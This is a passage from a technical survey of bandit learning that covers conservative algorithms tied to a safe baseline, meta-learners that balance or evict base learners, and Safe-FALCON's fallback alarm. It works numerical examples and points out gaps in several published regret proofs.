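The proof as written has a gap here. The resulting bound on the exploratory learner's regret is an average for an action chosen in advance, but the argument that each completed phase has gained enough applies it to the action that looks best in the data when the phase ends. That action may look best partly through luck. If someone flips ten fair coins 100 times each, each coin averages 50 heads, but the highest count among the ten averages about 58. Müller and colleagues avoid the problem because their bound holds in every run for all actions at once. *Three Worlds*,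 by the same three authors, discusses this distinction and proves the stronger kind of bound that such a restart rule needs.

The delay term also looks too small. Hu and colleagues state that delays add regret of order √(D/δ), and they prove a lower bound of the same order for learners with baseline regret of at most log D. But the slack is of order √D/δ, and a phase can continue until the baseline has fallen that far behind. The proof's bound for a single phase includes this larger term, and the factor 1/δ disappears only when they add up the phases. As written, the proof supports a delay term of order √D/δ, which is 4.5 times larger when δ is 0.05.

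### Prudent-Banker in simulation

The simulations had 100 arms and 50,000 rounds, divided into 500 blocks with different mean losses. The baseline gave a probability of 0.901 to the arm that turned out best over the whole run and 0.001 to each of the others. Hu and colleagues tested immediate feedback, moderately varying delays and delays that were occasionally very long.

In all three cases, the gap between Prudent-Banker's total loss and the baseline's stayed bounded, and with delays Prudent-Banker repeatedly had the lower total loss. With immediate feedback, w rose to 1 and stayed there, while with delays it rose and fell as hard restarts returned the learner to the baseline. Prudent-Banker had lower regret than a conservative version of EXP3-IX, another adversarial learner. Conservative UCB came slightly closer to the best arm, but its default in this test was already the best arm.

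This setup leaves little room to improve on the baseline, which already plays the best fixed arm 90% of the time. The simulated learner must also have used smaller constants than the theory prescribes. With the prescribed constants, w could hardly have risen to 1, because the threshold starts at about 94,000 when δ = 0.001 and T = 50,000, and no arm could lose that much in the whole run.

### Finding the budget from the data

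Setting R in phased aggression requires knowing T, and an R of order √T is too cautious when the problem is easy. Suppose the losses have fixed means, and the best of five options is better than the others by Δ = 0.1. If the exploratory learner sees all losses, its regret is of order (log K)/Δ, or about 16, and does not grow with T. The adversarial limit is of order √(T log K), or about 1,270 for a million rounds. A learner that sets R from the larger figure waits far longer than necessary before it leaves the baseline.

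*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu et al.) presents COMPASS-Hedge, which estimates R as it runs, starting from R = 2. When the exploratory learner's observed regret exceeds R, the algorithm at least doubles R and returns to a low weight on exploration. Otherwise it doubles the weight as usual once the baseline is more than 2R behind. On easy problems R stays small, so the algorithm needs less evidence to leave the baseline.

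The algorithm does not need to know T or whether the losses are adversarial. Its regret is of order √(T log K)·(log T)² against an adversary that reacts only mildly to the learner's past choices. If losses have fixed means and there is a single best option, the bound is log K·(log T)²/Δ. Here too the abstract gives the baseline regret as O(1), while the theorem proves O((log T)²).

COMPASS-Hedge requires full information, meaning the learner must see the losses of all options after every round. The baseline can therefore be a single fixed option, because the learner doesn't have to play the alternatives to learn about them. The algorithm suits an investor, who can look up the return of every stock, but not the manager of a website. Hu and colleagues tested it on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024. It stayed close to SPY, a fund that tracks the whole index, while two versions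 of Hedge, a standard learner for full information, fell substantially behind the fund. Its regret relative to Nvidia, the best single stock of the period, was also much lower than theirs. The test covers a single market history, so it is weak evidence of how often the algorithm would do as well.

*Three Worlds* extends the idea to partial feedback with an algorithm called DUET. In each round, the learner chooses a set of items, such as a slate of recommendations, and sees the loss of each item it chose. An ordinary bandit is the special case where each set has one item. The baseline must include every item with probability at least δ, but it doesn't have to use every set. For example, a baseline that shows items 1 and 2 half the time and items 2 and 3 the other half provides data on all three items. The learner can then estimate the loss of showing items 1 and 3 together, even though the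 baseline never shows that pair.

DUET applies two tests after each round. If the exploratory learner's estimated regret exceeds R, DUET doubles R and restarts with a small weight. Otherwise, if the baseline is more than 4R behind the best action, it doubles the weight. The order matters because DUET then raises the weight only when the exploratory learner's estimated regret is at most R, which ensures that the current phase has gained enough to offset any losses in the next one.

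Every doubling of R starts a new series of phases, each of which can lose up to 2 in the single-item case, so expected baseline regret grows like log T. With δ = 0.05, this regret is at most 44 for 10,000 rounds and 58 for a million, compared with 1 for the algorithm of Müller and colleagues. That algorithm has to know T, and it does not achieve faster rates when losses have fixed means. DUET's regret against an adversary is of order √(T/δ), up to logarithmic factors. This is the better dependence on δ, and DUET's proof does not have the gap found in Prudent-Banker's. If losses have fixed means and one action is best, DUET's regret grows only like (log T)⁴/(δΔ).

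The paper is theoretical, and its algorithm, DUET, would be slow for large slates because it keeps a separate weight for every possible slate while it still mixes in the baseline. Choosing slates of five items from 20 requires 15,504 weights.

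## Evicting learners that break their promised regret

Unlike the schemes so far, regret bound balancing and elimination (Pacchiano et al., 2020) does not need a baseline that the operator already trusts. Its meta-learner chooses among base learners by their candidate regret bounds and evicts a learner once the data rule out its bound.

### Keeping the bounds equal

Suppose two base learners run the UCB rule on the website. One uses narrow confidence intervals and has a candidate regret bound of √n after n plays. The other uses wide intervals and has a bound of 4√n. If the narrow learner settles on a poor page, its regret grows linearly and its bound fails.

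In each round, the meta-learner computes every active learner's bound from the number of plays that learner has had so far, and plays the learner with the lowest bound. That learner's bound then rises until another one is lower. No bound rises by more than 1 per play, so the active learners' bounds never differ by more than 1. The narrow learner needs 16 times as many plays as the wide learner for their bounds to be equal. After 17,000 rounds, the narrow learner has had 16,000 plays and the wide learner 1,000, and both bounds are about 126.

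If both bounds hold, total regret is at most about 253. With an even split of the plays, the limit would be 461, because the wide learner's bound would rise to 369. In general, balancing keeps total regret within about M times the smallest bound, where M is the number of base learners.

Balancing is useful when some bounds may be false, because it runs every learner long enough to compare their results. An operator who knew that all the bounds held could just run the learner with the lowest bound.

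### The eviction test

The test compares two estimates of μ⋆, the mean reward of the best policy. Let Aᵢ be the average reward of base learner i over its nᵢ plays, and let

w(n) = c·√(ln(M·ln n / δ) / n)

be the allowance for chance after n plays, where c is a constant and δ is the permitted probability of failure. No learner can do better on average than the best policy, so every learner j gives a lower bound:

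μ⋆ ≥ Aⱼ − w(nⱼ).

A well-specified learner also gives an upper bound. If its total regret is at most Rᵢ(nᵢ), then its plays fell short of the best policy by at most Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ on average, so

μ⋆ ≤ Aᵢ + Rᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ + w(nᵢ).

The meta-learner evicts learner i if this upper bound is below the lower bound from some other active learner. The two bounds then contradict each other, so learner i must have violated its candidate regret bound, unless random variation was larger than the bounds allow for.

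With probability at least 1 − δ, the allowances hold for all learners in all rounds. A well-specified learner's upper bound is then at least μ⋆, and every learner's lower bound is at most μ⋆, so the meta-learner never evicts that learner.

The table applies the test to the example after 17,000 rounds, with c = 1, M = 2 and δ = 0.05.

| | Narrow learner | Wide learner |
|---|---|---|
| Plays | 16,000 | 1,000 |
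| Candidate regret per play | 0.008 | 0.126 |
| Allowance for chance | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Shortfall in average reward that leads to eviction | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The narrow learner's candidate bound allows almost no regret per play, so most of its permitted shortfall comes from uncertainty about the wide learner, which has been played only a few times.

Detection can be slow. Suppose the best page earns 0.60 and the wide learner has found it, while the narrow learner is stuck on a page that earns 0.45. If the averages match these means, the narrow learner is evicted after about 7,750 rounds. By then it has been played about 7,300 times and has lost about 1,090 clicks, although its candidate bound allowed only 85.

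A learner that remains active may still be misspecified, but the test limits its regret. If a narrow learner is still active after 17,000 rounds, its average reward can be at most 0.10 below the wide learner's. If the wide learner is well-specified, its regret is at most 0.13 per play. Adding the allowances for chance limits the narrow learner's regret to about 0.32 per play, or roughly 5,200 in total.

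### What the regret bound promises

Suppose every candidate bound has the form dᵢ·C·√n, where C is a factor common to all the learners and dᵢ, which is at least 1, measures how hard learner i's task is. In a linear model, for example, dᵢ could be the number of features. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, total regret after every number of rounds T is of order

(M + √B·d⋆)·d⋆·C·√T,

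up to logarithmic factors. B is the number of misspecified learners, and d⋆ is the value of dᵢ for the best well-specified learner. The theorem assumes that there is at least one.

The best well-specified learner, run alone, would have a regret bound of d⋆·C·√T, so the expression in parentheses is the factor by which not knowing which learner that is increases the bound. If only the wide learner is well-specified, then M = 2, B = 1, d⋆ = 4 and C = 1, and the factor is 6. Over 17,000 rounds, the bound is about 3,100, versus 520 for the wide learner alone. With the theorem's constants and logarithms included and c = 1, it is about 11,600, more than two-thirds of the largest possible regret.

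This guarantee does not ensure a minimum reward at every round. In the example the bound is 24√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, which exceeds T for the first 576 rounds, so a learner that earned nothing in those rounds would still satisfy it. If the current page has a mean of 0.5, the guarantee ensures at least 90% of the page's expected total reward only after about 230,000 rounds, when 24√T drops below 0.05·T.

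The regret bound is smaller if each misspecified learner keeps losing at least some amount Δ per play, as a linear learner usually does when its model omits an important feature. The bound is then of order M·d⋆·C·√T plus, for each misspecified learner i, a term of order C²·(d⋆⁴ + d⋆·dᵢ)/Δ that hardly grows with T. With Δ = 0.15, the example's bound after a million rounds is about 9,700 instead of 24,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

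### A fixed safe arm as a base learner

An operator could add the current page to the pool as a base learner that always shows it. Pacchiano and colleagues do not discuss safe arms, so what follows is a deduction from their algorithm and theorem.

The page needs a candidate bound. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its regret after n plays is at most n. If we use n as the bound, the meta-learner can never evict the page, because the page's upper bound on μ⋆ is always above 1.

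The safe page remains available throughout, but the meta-learner rarely shows it. Balancing the safe page's regret bound of n against the other learner's bound of √n gives the safe page 100 plays by the time the other learner has 10,000, or about 1% of the traffic.

One hundred plays of the safe page provide little evidence against a bad learner. The meta-learner evicts the other learner only if its average is about 0.26 below the safe page's. If the safe page earns 0.5 clicks per round and the other learner earns 0.25, the other learner is still active after 10,100 rounds and has lost about 2,500 clicks. A 10% floor would have limited the loss to 505 clicks.

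The theorem doesn't usefully limit the regret here either. In its general form, a misspecified learner with nᵢ plays can add up to (nᵢ/n⋆)·R⋆(n⋆) to the regret, where n⋆ is the number of plays of a well-specified learner and R⋆ is its candidate bound. If the safe page is the only well-specified option, R⋆(n⋆) is n⋆ and the expression equals nᵢ. This is no better than the trivial bound, since no learner can lose more than 1 per play.

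A tighter candidate bound gives the safe page more traffic. If the operator believes that no policy beats the page by more than 0.01, the bound can be 0.01·n, and the page has 10,000 plays when the other learner has 10,000. But if some policy is better by 0.1, this bound is false and the meta-learner may evict the safe page. It evicts the page only when another learner has a better record, but that learner's policy can still get worse later, with the fallback gone.

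### CORRAL reweights learners instead of evicting them

An earlier meta-learner, CORRAL, keeps all base learners and changes the probability of choosing each one. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) designed it to give slow starters enough feedback to improve (*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*).

CORRAL draws a base learner at random in each round and divides its loss by the probability of drawing it, as the learners with adversarial rewards do. A learner that had a 1% chance of being drawn and incurred a loss of 1 therefore gets an estimated loss of 100. EXP3, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, would multiply that learner's weight by e^(−100η), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the learner's probability would drop from 1% to about 0.00005%, and the learner might never act again.

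CORRAL instead adds at most η times the estimated loss to the *inverse* of the probability. The inverse rises from 100 to at most 110, so the learner keeps a probability of at least 0.9%. Whenever a learner's probability falls to about half its previous low, CORRAL also raises that learner's learning rate so that it can regain probability faster if its results improve. A small amount of uniform exploration keeps every probability above 1/(MT). This minimum does very little for a safe arm, because it guarantees an average of only 1/M plays over the whole run.

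The approach needs base learners that can handle irregular feedback. Agarwal and colleagues show that there are pairs of base learners for which every meta-learner has regret of order T, even though one of the pair would have constant regret if it ran alone. That learner fails when it does not control every round. They therefore require base learners to be stable, meaning that their regret grows only in a controlled way as the rescaled losses get larger. They show that most existing bandit algorithms meet this condition, some after simple changes.

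*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a wrapper that removes the need to check stability case by case when rewards come from fixed distributions. The wrapper has the chosen base learner act twice. The learner first follows its current policy and learns from the result, then replays one of its past policies, chosen at random. CORRAL receives only the reward from the replay. If the base learner's regret after s plays is at most U(s), the replay's expected regret is of order U(s)/s, which shrinks steadily even if the learner's latest policy is erratic. The drawback is that the wrapper must store every past policy.

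CORRAL's learning rate should depend on the best learner's regret, which the operator usually does not know. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound for the two-learner example with T = 17,000 is about 1,100 if the operator knows that the best learner's factor is 4. Otherwise it is about 3,300, close to the 3,100 for balancing. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives replacements for CORRAL's update rule that are simpler to analyze and have better logarithmic factors.

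### Limits for every meta-learner

A single bandit learner can have regret of order log T when one arm is clearly best, but a meta-learner cannot always preserve this rate. The paper on the replay wrapper gives an example with two base learners, one of which has zero regret, where any meta-learner has regret of at least order √T/log T.

In this problem, the worse learner keeps improving, and its gap to the better one after t rounds is about 1/(√t·log t). Detecting a gap of size g takes about 1/g² plays, which here is t·(log t)², always more than the t rounds played so far. The meta-learner therefore never has enough data to identify the better learner. It keeps choosing the wrong one in a constant fraction of rounds, and the gaps add up to √T/log T. This doesn't contradict the better bounds for misspecified learners that fail clearly, because those bounds assume that the loss per play doesn't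 shrink this way.

Pacchiano and colleagues also prove that if the best learner's regret grows like T^x, and the meta-learner knows neither x nor the best achievable reward, then on some problems the meta-learner's regret grows faster than T^x.

The extra factor of d⋆ in the balancing bound has a similar explanation. *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* (Marinov and Zimmert, 2021) studies nested classes of policies, where each class contains the smaller ones. With K actions, a learner that considers only one class can achieve regret of order √(L·K·T), where L is the logarithm of the number of policies in that class. Researchers had asked whether one learner could come close to this regret for all classes at once.

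It cannot. For any chosen value q, a meta-learner can have regret of order max(q, L/q)·√(K·T) to every class, apart from a factor that depends on the number of classes, and no meta-learner can improve on this trade-off by more than such factors and logarithms. For instance, take a simple class with L = 1 and a complex one with L = 100:

| Learner | Factor for the simple class | Factor for the complex class |
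|---|---|---|
| Separate learner for each class | 1 | 10 |
| Meta-learner with q = 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Meta-learner with q = 10 | 10 | 10 |

A meta-learner that does as well as possible on the simple class has ten times as much regret as necessary on the complex one. In the notation of the balancing bound, d⋆ is √L, so the factor of 100 is d⋆². When reward distributions are fixed, the lower bound applies to learners that choose a policy before seeing the current visitor's context.

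Balancing also relies on fixed reward distributions, because it compares averages that different learners earned in different rounds. If rewards can change arbitrarily, a good learner that happened to act in bad rounds would look misspecified. In *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022), Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile adapt the balancing schedule and the eviction tests so that one algorithm handles both fixed distributions and adversarial rewards. For nested linear bandits, it matches CORRAL's guarantee against adversarial rewards, but with high probability instead of only on average. If rewards have fixed distributions and there is a clear gap, its guarantee is better.

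### Estimating the bounds from results

Candidate regret bounds from theory are usually far too large, and balancing divides plays according to these bounds alone until it evicts a learner. Two learners with the same bound get equal numbers of plays even if one has earned clearly more reward. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate each learner's regret as it runs. They define a learner's regret coefficient after n plays as its actual regret so far divided by √n, or a preset minimum d_min if that is larger.

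D³RB (Doubling Data-Driven Regret Balancing) starts every learner's estimated coefficient d̂ at d_min. It plays the learner with the lowest d̂·√n, then applies the eviction test to it with d̂·√n as the candidate bound. If the learner fails, D³RB doubles its d̂ and keeps it. Balanced plays are proportional to 1/d̂², so each doubling cuts the learner's plays to a quarter relative to the others. A learner that fails repeatedly is played rarely, but it can be played more often again if the others also turn out to be worse than their estimates.

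ED²RB, the estimating version, calculates d̂ directly. If a learner has averaged 0.45 over 400 plays with an allowance for chance of 0.05, and another learner's lower bound is 0.60, then d̂ is √400·(0.60 − 0.05 − 0.45) = 2. ED²RB also never lets d̂·√n fall, or more than double in one step, so a few unusual rewards can't upset the balance.

With a fixed safe arm, D³RB limits the damage in the long run but provides no floor at the start. Suppose the safe page has a mean of 0.5, the learner is stuck at 0.25, d_min = 1, the test constants are the same as before, and observed averages match the true means. D³RB then divides the first 1,040 rounds equally between the two, after which it doubles the bad learner's coefficient twice in quick succession. After 10,000 rounds, the bad learner has had about 590 plays and lost about 150 clicks, compared with 2,500 under the preset bounds of n and √n. But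 130 of those 150 clicks are lost in the first 1,040 rounds, when a 10% floor would have allowed a loss of only 52.

With probability at least 1 − δ, both algorithms have regret of order

d⋆·M·√T + d⋆²·√(M·T),

where d⋆ now comes from the regret that the best base learner actually had in this run. For D³RB it is the highest value that learner's coefficient reached, while ED²RB can benefit if the coefficient later falls. A learner that does far better than its theory predicts, or just has a lucky run, lowers the bound. The meta-learner can even have lower expected regret than any of its base learners, because with several unreliable learners it is more likely that at least one of them is having a good run.

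Pacchiano and colleagues tested the algorithms on six simulated problems with 100 runs each. The table gives the average final regret. In the column for preset bounds, the meta-learner balances several copies of each base learner, with a different candidate bound for each copy. In the last column, the meta-learner uses the plain UCB rule and treats base learners as ordinary arms.

| Problem | D³RB | ED²RB | Preset bounds | CORRAL | UCB |
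|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arms, identical base learners | 431 | 560 | 6,452 | 5,498 | 574 |
| Five arms, different confidence widths | 1,608 | 1,413 | 3,452 | 2,807 | 918 |
| Linear, different exploration rates | 1,150 | 1,135 | 3,169 | 2,605 | 3,052 |
| Linear with contexts, different exploration rates | 411 | 406 | 1,073 | 1,632 | 1,644 |
| Linear, different numbers of features | 1,733 | 1,556 | 4,223 | 3,166 | 3,932 |
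| Linear with contexts, different numbers of features | 2,347 | 2,365 | 6,258 | 5,294 | 5,718 |

Balancing with preset bounds had 2.1 to 15 times the regret of D³RB, partly because each extra copy has to learn from its own share of the plays. UCB did well only on the five-armed problems, where good base learners quickly settle on an arm and then behave like ordinary arms. The environments were deliberately simple, so the results mainly show how the meta-learners perform with different pools of base learners.

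### Choosing networks and step sizes during training

Training a reinforcement-learning agent usually involves trying many settings and discarding most of the runs. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) uses D³RB to divide a single training budget among several agents. In each round, the selected agent plays one episode and learns from it.

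In one experiment, three agents learned to play Atari games with neural networks of different designs. When trained separately, one design was the best on all four games and another failed on nearly all of them. D³RB reached performance comparable to the best design's and divided the training as follows:

| Game | Intermediate design | Best design | Weakest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
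| Ms. Pac-Man | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The best design always got the most training, but on Ms. Pac-Man its lead was only one percentage point. The weakest design still used between 19% and 28% of the episodes because it was demoted rather than evicted.

Afshar and Pacchiano state that an agent's share is proportional to 1/d², where d is its regret coefficient, so agents with coefficients of 1, 2 and 2 would get 67%, 17% and 17%. The proof supports this only up to constant factors, because D³RB keeps its estimated bounds within a factor of three of each other rather than equal, and its estimates of d can also be inaccurate.

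A second experiment compared six meta-learners on simulated robot control. The five agents used the same algorithm, PPO, with step sizes from 0.01 down to 0.000001; the step size controls how much an agent changes its policy after each batch of experience. D³RB and ED²RB achieved the highest rewards. UCB led at first but then stopped improving, because it kept choosing a step size that worked well early in training and rarely tried the ones that were better later. Balancing with fixed theoretical bounds also did much worse than D³RB. The curves in both experiments average only three runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

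The same mechanism can guard against bad random initializations. If a training run fails with probability γ, depending on its initialization, then M independent copies all fail with probability γ^M. With γ = 0.3, four copies reduce this to 0.8%. D³RB then directs training toward the copies that succeed, but its regret bound grows with M.

### Using a prior instead of candidate bounds

*Bayesian Online Model Selection* replaces both preset and estimated bounds with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible reward means. The meta-learner updates this distribution after every reward, whichever base learner earned it. In each round it draws one set of plausible means, calculates the total regret each base learner's past actions would have under those means, and picks the one with the lowest total.

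Suppose the draw gives pages A, B and C means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A base learner that has shown A and B 50 times each would have a regret of 50 × 0.1 = 5. Another that has shown A 10 times and C 20 times would have a regret of 20 × 0.3 = 6. The meta-learner picks the first, even though it has been played more often. A base learner with few plays has had little chance to accumulate regret, so the meta-learner also returns to rarely played learners without a separate allowance for exploration.

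Afshar and colleagues prove that regret, averaged over problems drawn from the prior, is at most of order d⋆·M·√T + √(M·T), up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows linearly with d⋆, whereas the earlier bounds grow with its square. It does not contradict Marinov and Zimmert's lower bound, which concerns the worst problem rather than the average. A company with one website could still face a problem where regret is much higher.

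If every base learner always plays one fixed arm, the method becomes Thompson sampling, which plays the arm that is best under the drawn means. The meta-learner therefore shows a fixed safe page with roughly the probability that it is the best page, given the data, and does not favor it for being reliable.

In simulations with six UCB learners with confidence widths from far too narrow to far too wide, the meta-learner's regret was close to that of the best learner. The method can also combine learners of different kinds. In one test, three arms had low rewards but together revealed which of eight other arms was best. A pool that included a learner designed to use this information had lower regret than Thompson sampling alone, which plays only arms that could be the best.

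The theorem requires a correct prior. Afshar and colleagues tested a meta-learner whose prior favored the wrong arm, in a problem with two arms and four base learners that used Thompson sampling. They averaged the results over 500 runs of 5,000 rounds. The meta-learner recovered when one of the base learners had the correct prior, but it was not competitive when none did. Letting all the base learners learn from every reward, including those that other learners earned, improved the results in every case.

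## Returning to an earlier policy when rewards drop

Balancing and eviction detect a failing learner by comparing it with other learners. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) presents Safe-FALCON, an algorithm that uses a single learner and compares its rewards with its earlier ones. Safe-FALCON starts without a trusted option. It records how well each of its policies has done, and if rewards drop too far, it returns permanently to one of them.

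### How a wrong model spoils its own data

The paper's example has two arms, and each visitor has a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Arm 1 has a mean reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.5 for everyone. The best policy uses arm 1 when x is above 0.5 and arm 2 otherwise, which earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 for either arm alone.

The learner is FALCON+, an earlier algorithm by Simchi-Levi and Xu. It works in epochs, each as long as all the previous ones together. At the start of each epoch, it fits a reward model to data from the previous epoch only. It then samples arms with the same formula as C-SquareCB, which plays arms with higher predicted rewards more often. It explores less in each new epoch. In this test it fits a straight line to each arm's rewards, which is the wrong shape for arm 1.

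The wrong shape does no harm as long as the learner picks arms at random. The best line for arm 1 is then 1.5x − 0.25, which crosses 0.5 exactly where x is 0.5, so the model recommends the right arm for every visitor. But once the learner follows that advice, only visitors with x above 0.5 see arm 1, and their mean reward is always 1. The next fit is a flat line at 1. The model now recommends arm 1 for everyone, and the average reward falls to 0.5. That mistake produces balanced data again, the following fit is good, and the cycle repeats. (Some exploration always remains, so the real swings are less regular.)

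In 50 simulations, average regret fell at first and then rose again. Individual runs swung between very low and very high regret from one epoch to the next. This didn't happen in the first seven or so epochs because the learner was still choosing almost at random. Waiting for more data doesn't solve the problem, because the learner explores less in later epochs and so produces more skewed data.

Wrong models are common, and some are deliberate. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that practitioners often choose a simpler model to stabilize learning.

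### The record and the alarm

Safe-FALCON adds two things to FALCON+. After epoch m, which lasted n rounds, it computes a lower bound on the expected reward of that epoch's policy:

average reward − √(ln(m²/δ′) / (2n)),

where δ′ is a confidence parameter. Suppose the policy of epoch 9 averaged 0.66 over 256 rounds, and the policy of epoch 11 averaged 0.64 over 1,024 rounds. With δ′ = 0.05, the lower bounds are 0.54 and 0.58, so the learner would rather return to the policy of epoch 11.

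The other addition is an alarm. Let l be the highest lower bound from completed epochs and τ₁ the length of the first epoch. After 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and at its end, the algorithm checks whether total reward is still at least

t·l − τ₁ − √(2t·ln((m + log₂ τ₁)³/δ′)) − E.

The square root allows for chance, and E allows for the regret that FALCON+ might have even with a correct model. If total reward is lower than this threshold, the learner switches to the policy with the highest lower bound and plays it in every remaining round.

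Take t = 4,096, τ₁ = 2, l = 0.6 and δ′ = 0.05. The allowance for chance is 296. If that were the only allowance, the alarm would sound when the average reward fell below about 0.527. (The overall failure probability in the theorem is 13 times δ′. Setting that to 5% instead lowers the figure to 0.519.)

But E is far larger, at 20.3·√K times the sum of √ξ over the rounds so far, where ξ bounds the squared error from fitting a model to finite data. Even with two arms and the smallest ξ the theory permits, E is about 16,700 after 4,096 rounds. The threshold is then negative, so the alarm cannot go off however badly the learner performs.

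Krishnamurthy and colleagues also propose a sharper test, which uses only the average reward in the current epoch. The table shows the average reward below which each test would trigger, with l fixed at 0.6.

| Round | Total reward, chance only | Total reward, full threshold | Current epoch, full threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.527 | never | never |
| 262,144 | 0.590 | 0.036 | 0.254 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.595 | 0.313 | 0.425 |

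After a million rounds, a learner that relied on the total-reward test could be 300,000 clicks behind its own best past policy without setting off the alarm. But the loose threshold also makes false alarms rare. If the model is well-specified, then with high probability the alarm never goes off during the run.

### What the regret bound covers

The bound depends on B, the mean squared error of the best model in the class, measured under the way of choosing actions that makes this error largest. The choice of actions may depend on the visitor only through a model in the class. B is zero if the class is well specified, and √B is roughly the size of a typical error.

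In early epochs the error from limited data is larger than B, so regret falls just as it would with a correct model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that, with high probability, the alarm stays silent until B has become the larger of the two. By then the record includes a policy whose expected reward is within order √(KB) of the best possible. If the alarm sounds later, the learner returns to a policy with at least as high a lower bound. If it never sounds, total reward must have stayed close to t·l. In both cases regret after T rounds is at most of order

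√(KB)·T + √K·(the sum of √ξ over all rounds).

The second term is the regret of FALCON+ with a correct model. For a linear model, this regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows in proportion to T, so a learner with a wrong model may keep losing reward forever.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for a learner that keeps the same model class. Suppose each of two pages gets 0.5 clicks from its own half of the visitors and none from the other half, and the model ignores who the visitor is. The best policy gets 0.5 clicks per round, while any policy based on the model gets 0.25. The loss per round is therefore 0.25, which equals √B in this example. With K arms, the same construction gives a loss of at least √(KB/2) per round, which matches the upper bound up to a constant. This lower bound would not apply to a learner that could switch to a richer class.

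The constant matters in practice. In the example with the straight lines, B is 1/16 and √(KB) is 0.35, which is more than the 0.25 per round that a learner would lose by showing arm 2 to everyone. With two arms and the constants in the proof, the guarantee for the fallback policy is uninformative unless √B is below about 0.033.

A small model error can also be harmless. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) studies linear models with d features in which the best action's expected reward exceeds that of any other action by at least Δ. If the model's error is below order Δ/√d, the paper's algorithm has the same regret bound as with a correct model, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm fits the model only to observations about which it was very uncertain. With 100 features and a reward gap of 0.1,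 the permitted error is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### One learner and one way back

The main alternative, from the similarly titled *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, runs about log T base learners with different guesses at the model's error and uses a meta-learner to choose among them. Safe-FALCON achieves the same order of loss from a wrong model with a single learner, and it does not require B as an input. It also avoids an extra √(log T) factor in regret, and that factor is about 3.7 for a million rounds.

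Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested Safe-FALCON on the two-arm example, again with 50 simulations and with both alarm tests. Average regret no longer rose in later epochs. The alarm sounded sometime after epoch 12, and regret per round then stayed constant in each run. This is the paper's only experiment, and it uses the problem that motivated the design. With the thresholds in the table, the alarm could not detect a drop from 0.75 to 0.5 until more than half a million rounds had passed.

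The switch is permanent, and learning stops when it happens. If the fallback policy earns 0.70 clicks per round and the best policy earns 0.75, the learner gets 50,000 fewer clicks over the next million rounds than it would with the best policy. It also continues any exploration the old policy included, but no longer learns from the results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that future algorithms could continue to experiment after the alarm.

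Safe-FALCON protects a company less than Conservative UCB does at the start. It chooses almost at random in its first epochs and doesn't guarantee a minimum reward based on the current page. After an alarm, expected reward is at least l in every round with high probability, if visitors don't change. An operator could enter the current page's known reward into the record from the beginning, because the proof only requires l to be a lower bound on what the best policy earns. The page would then be available as a fallback, but the loose threshold would still allow large losses before the switch.

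Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, generalize FALCON to large action sets while refitting the model only about log T times. Their analysis can also handle a misspecified model. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) measures regret against the best policy in a chosen class. It requires conditions on that class and on the noise rather than a correct reward model.

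### Why choosing a model class can be costly

An operator worried about using the wrong model could use a richer one, but a richer model needs more data. In ordinary supervised learning, the operator can easily choose by cross-validation, fitting every candidate model and keeping the one that predicts held-out data best. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019) points out that an online learner has to find the right model class while making decisions it cannot take back. Model selection would be "costless" if the learner could still do as well, up to logarithmic factors, as one that knew the right class in advance.

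Marinov and Zimmert proved a trade-off between simple and complex classes that rules this out in general. Their proof uses a problem with three actions. Action 3 always has a loss of 1/2 − Δ/4, and taking it reveals nothing about the other two. The simple class contains only the policy that always takes action 3. The complex class adds k policies that each pick action 1 or 2, in effect by a coin flip for each visitor. The losses of actions 1 and 2 always sum to 1, so trying either one reveals how all k policies would have done. Either all k policies have a mean loss of 1/2, or exactly one has a lower mean loss of 1/2 − Δ/2.

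When Δ = 0.1, a good policy has a mean loss 0.05 below the others. With a billion policies, the luckiest useless one will also be 0.05 ahead after about 4,100 trials, so the learner needs roughly that many to tell whether a good policy exists. If all the policies are useless, each trial loses Δ/4 in reward, and these trials together lose about 100. A learner that must keep its regret to action 3 well below 100 therefore cannot find out whether there is a good policy, or which one it is. If there is one, the learner forgoes 25,000 in reward over a million rounds.

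In a variant of the result, an opponent moves the best arm whenever the learner has tried the risky arms almost often enough to find it, while a safe arm always keeps 7/8 of the best arm's advantage. If the learner's regret relative to the safe arm is at most C·√(KT), its regret relative to the best sequence of arms with S changes is of order (S/C)·√(KT). For C = 1 and S = 16, that is four times the √(SKT) regret that a learner can achieve when it knows S.

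These impossibility results depend on exactly how the question is posed. For learners that see all losses, Marinov and Zimmert also used their three-action problem to rule out a regret bound that improves both when losses differ little between options and when many options are nearly as good as the best. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, have since proved a similar bound by weighting the options differently when measuring how much their losses vary. Their bound takes the desired form only once the total variation exceeds the logarithm of the number of options.

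### When the choice costs little

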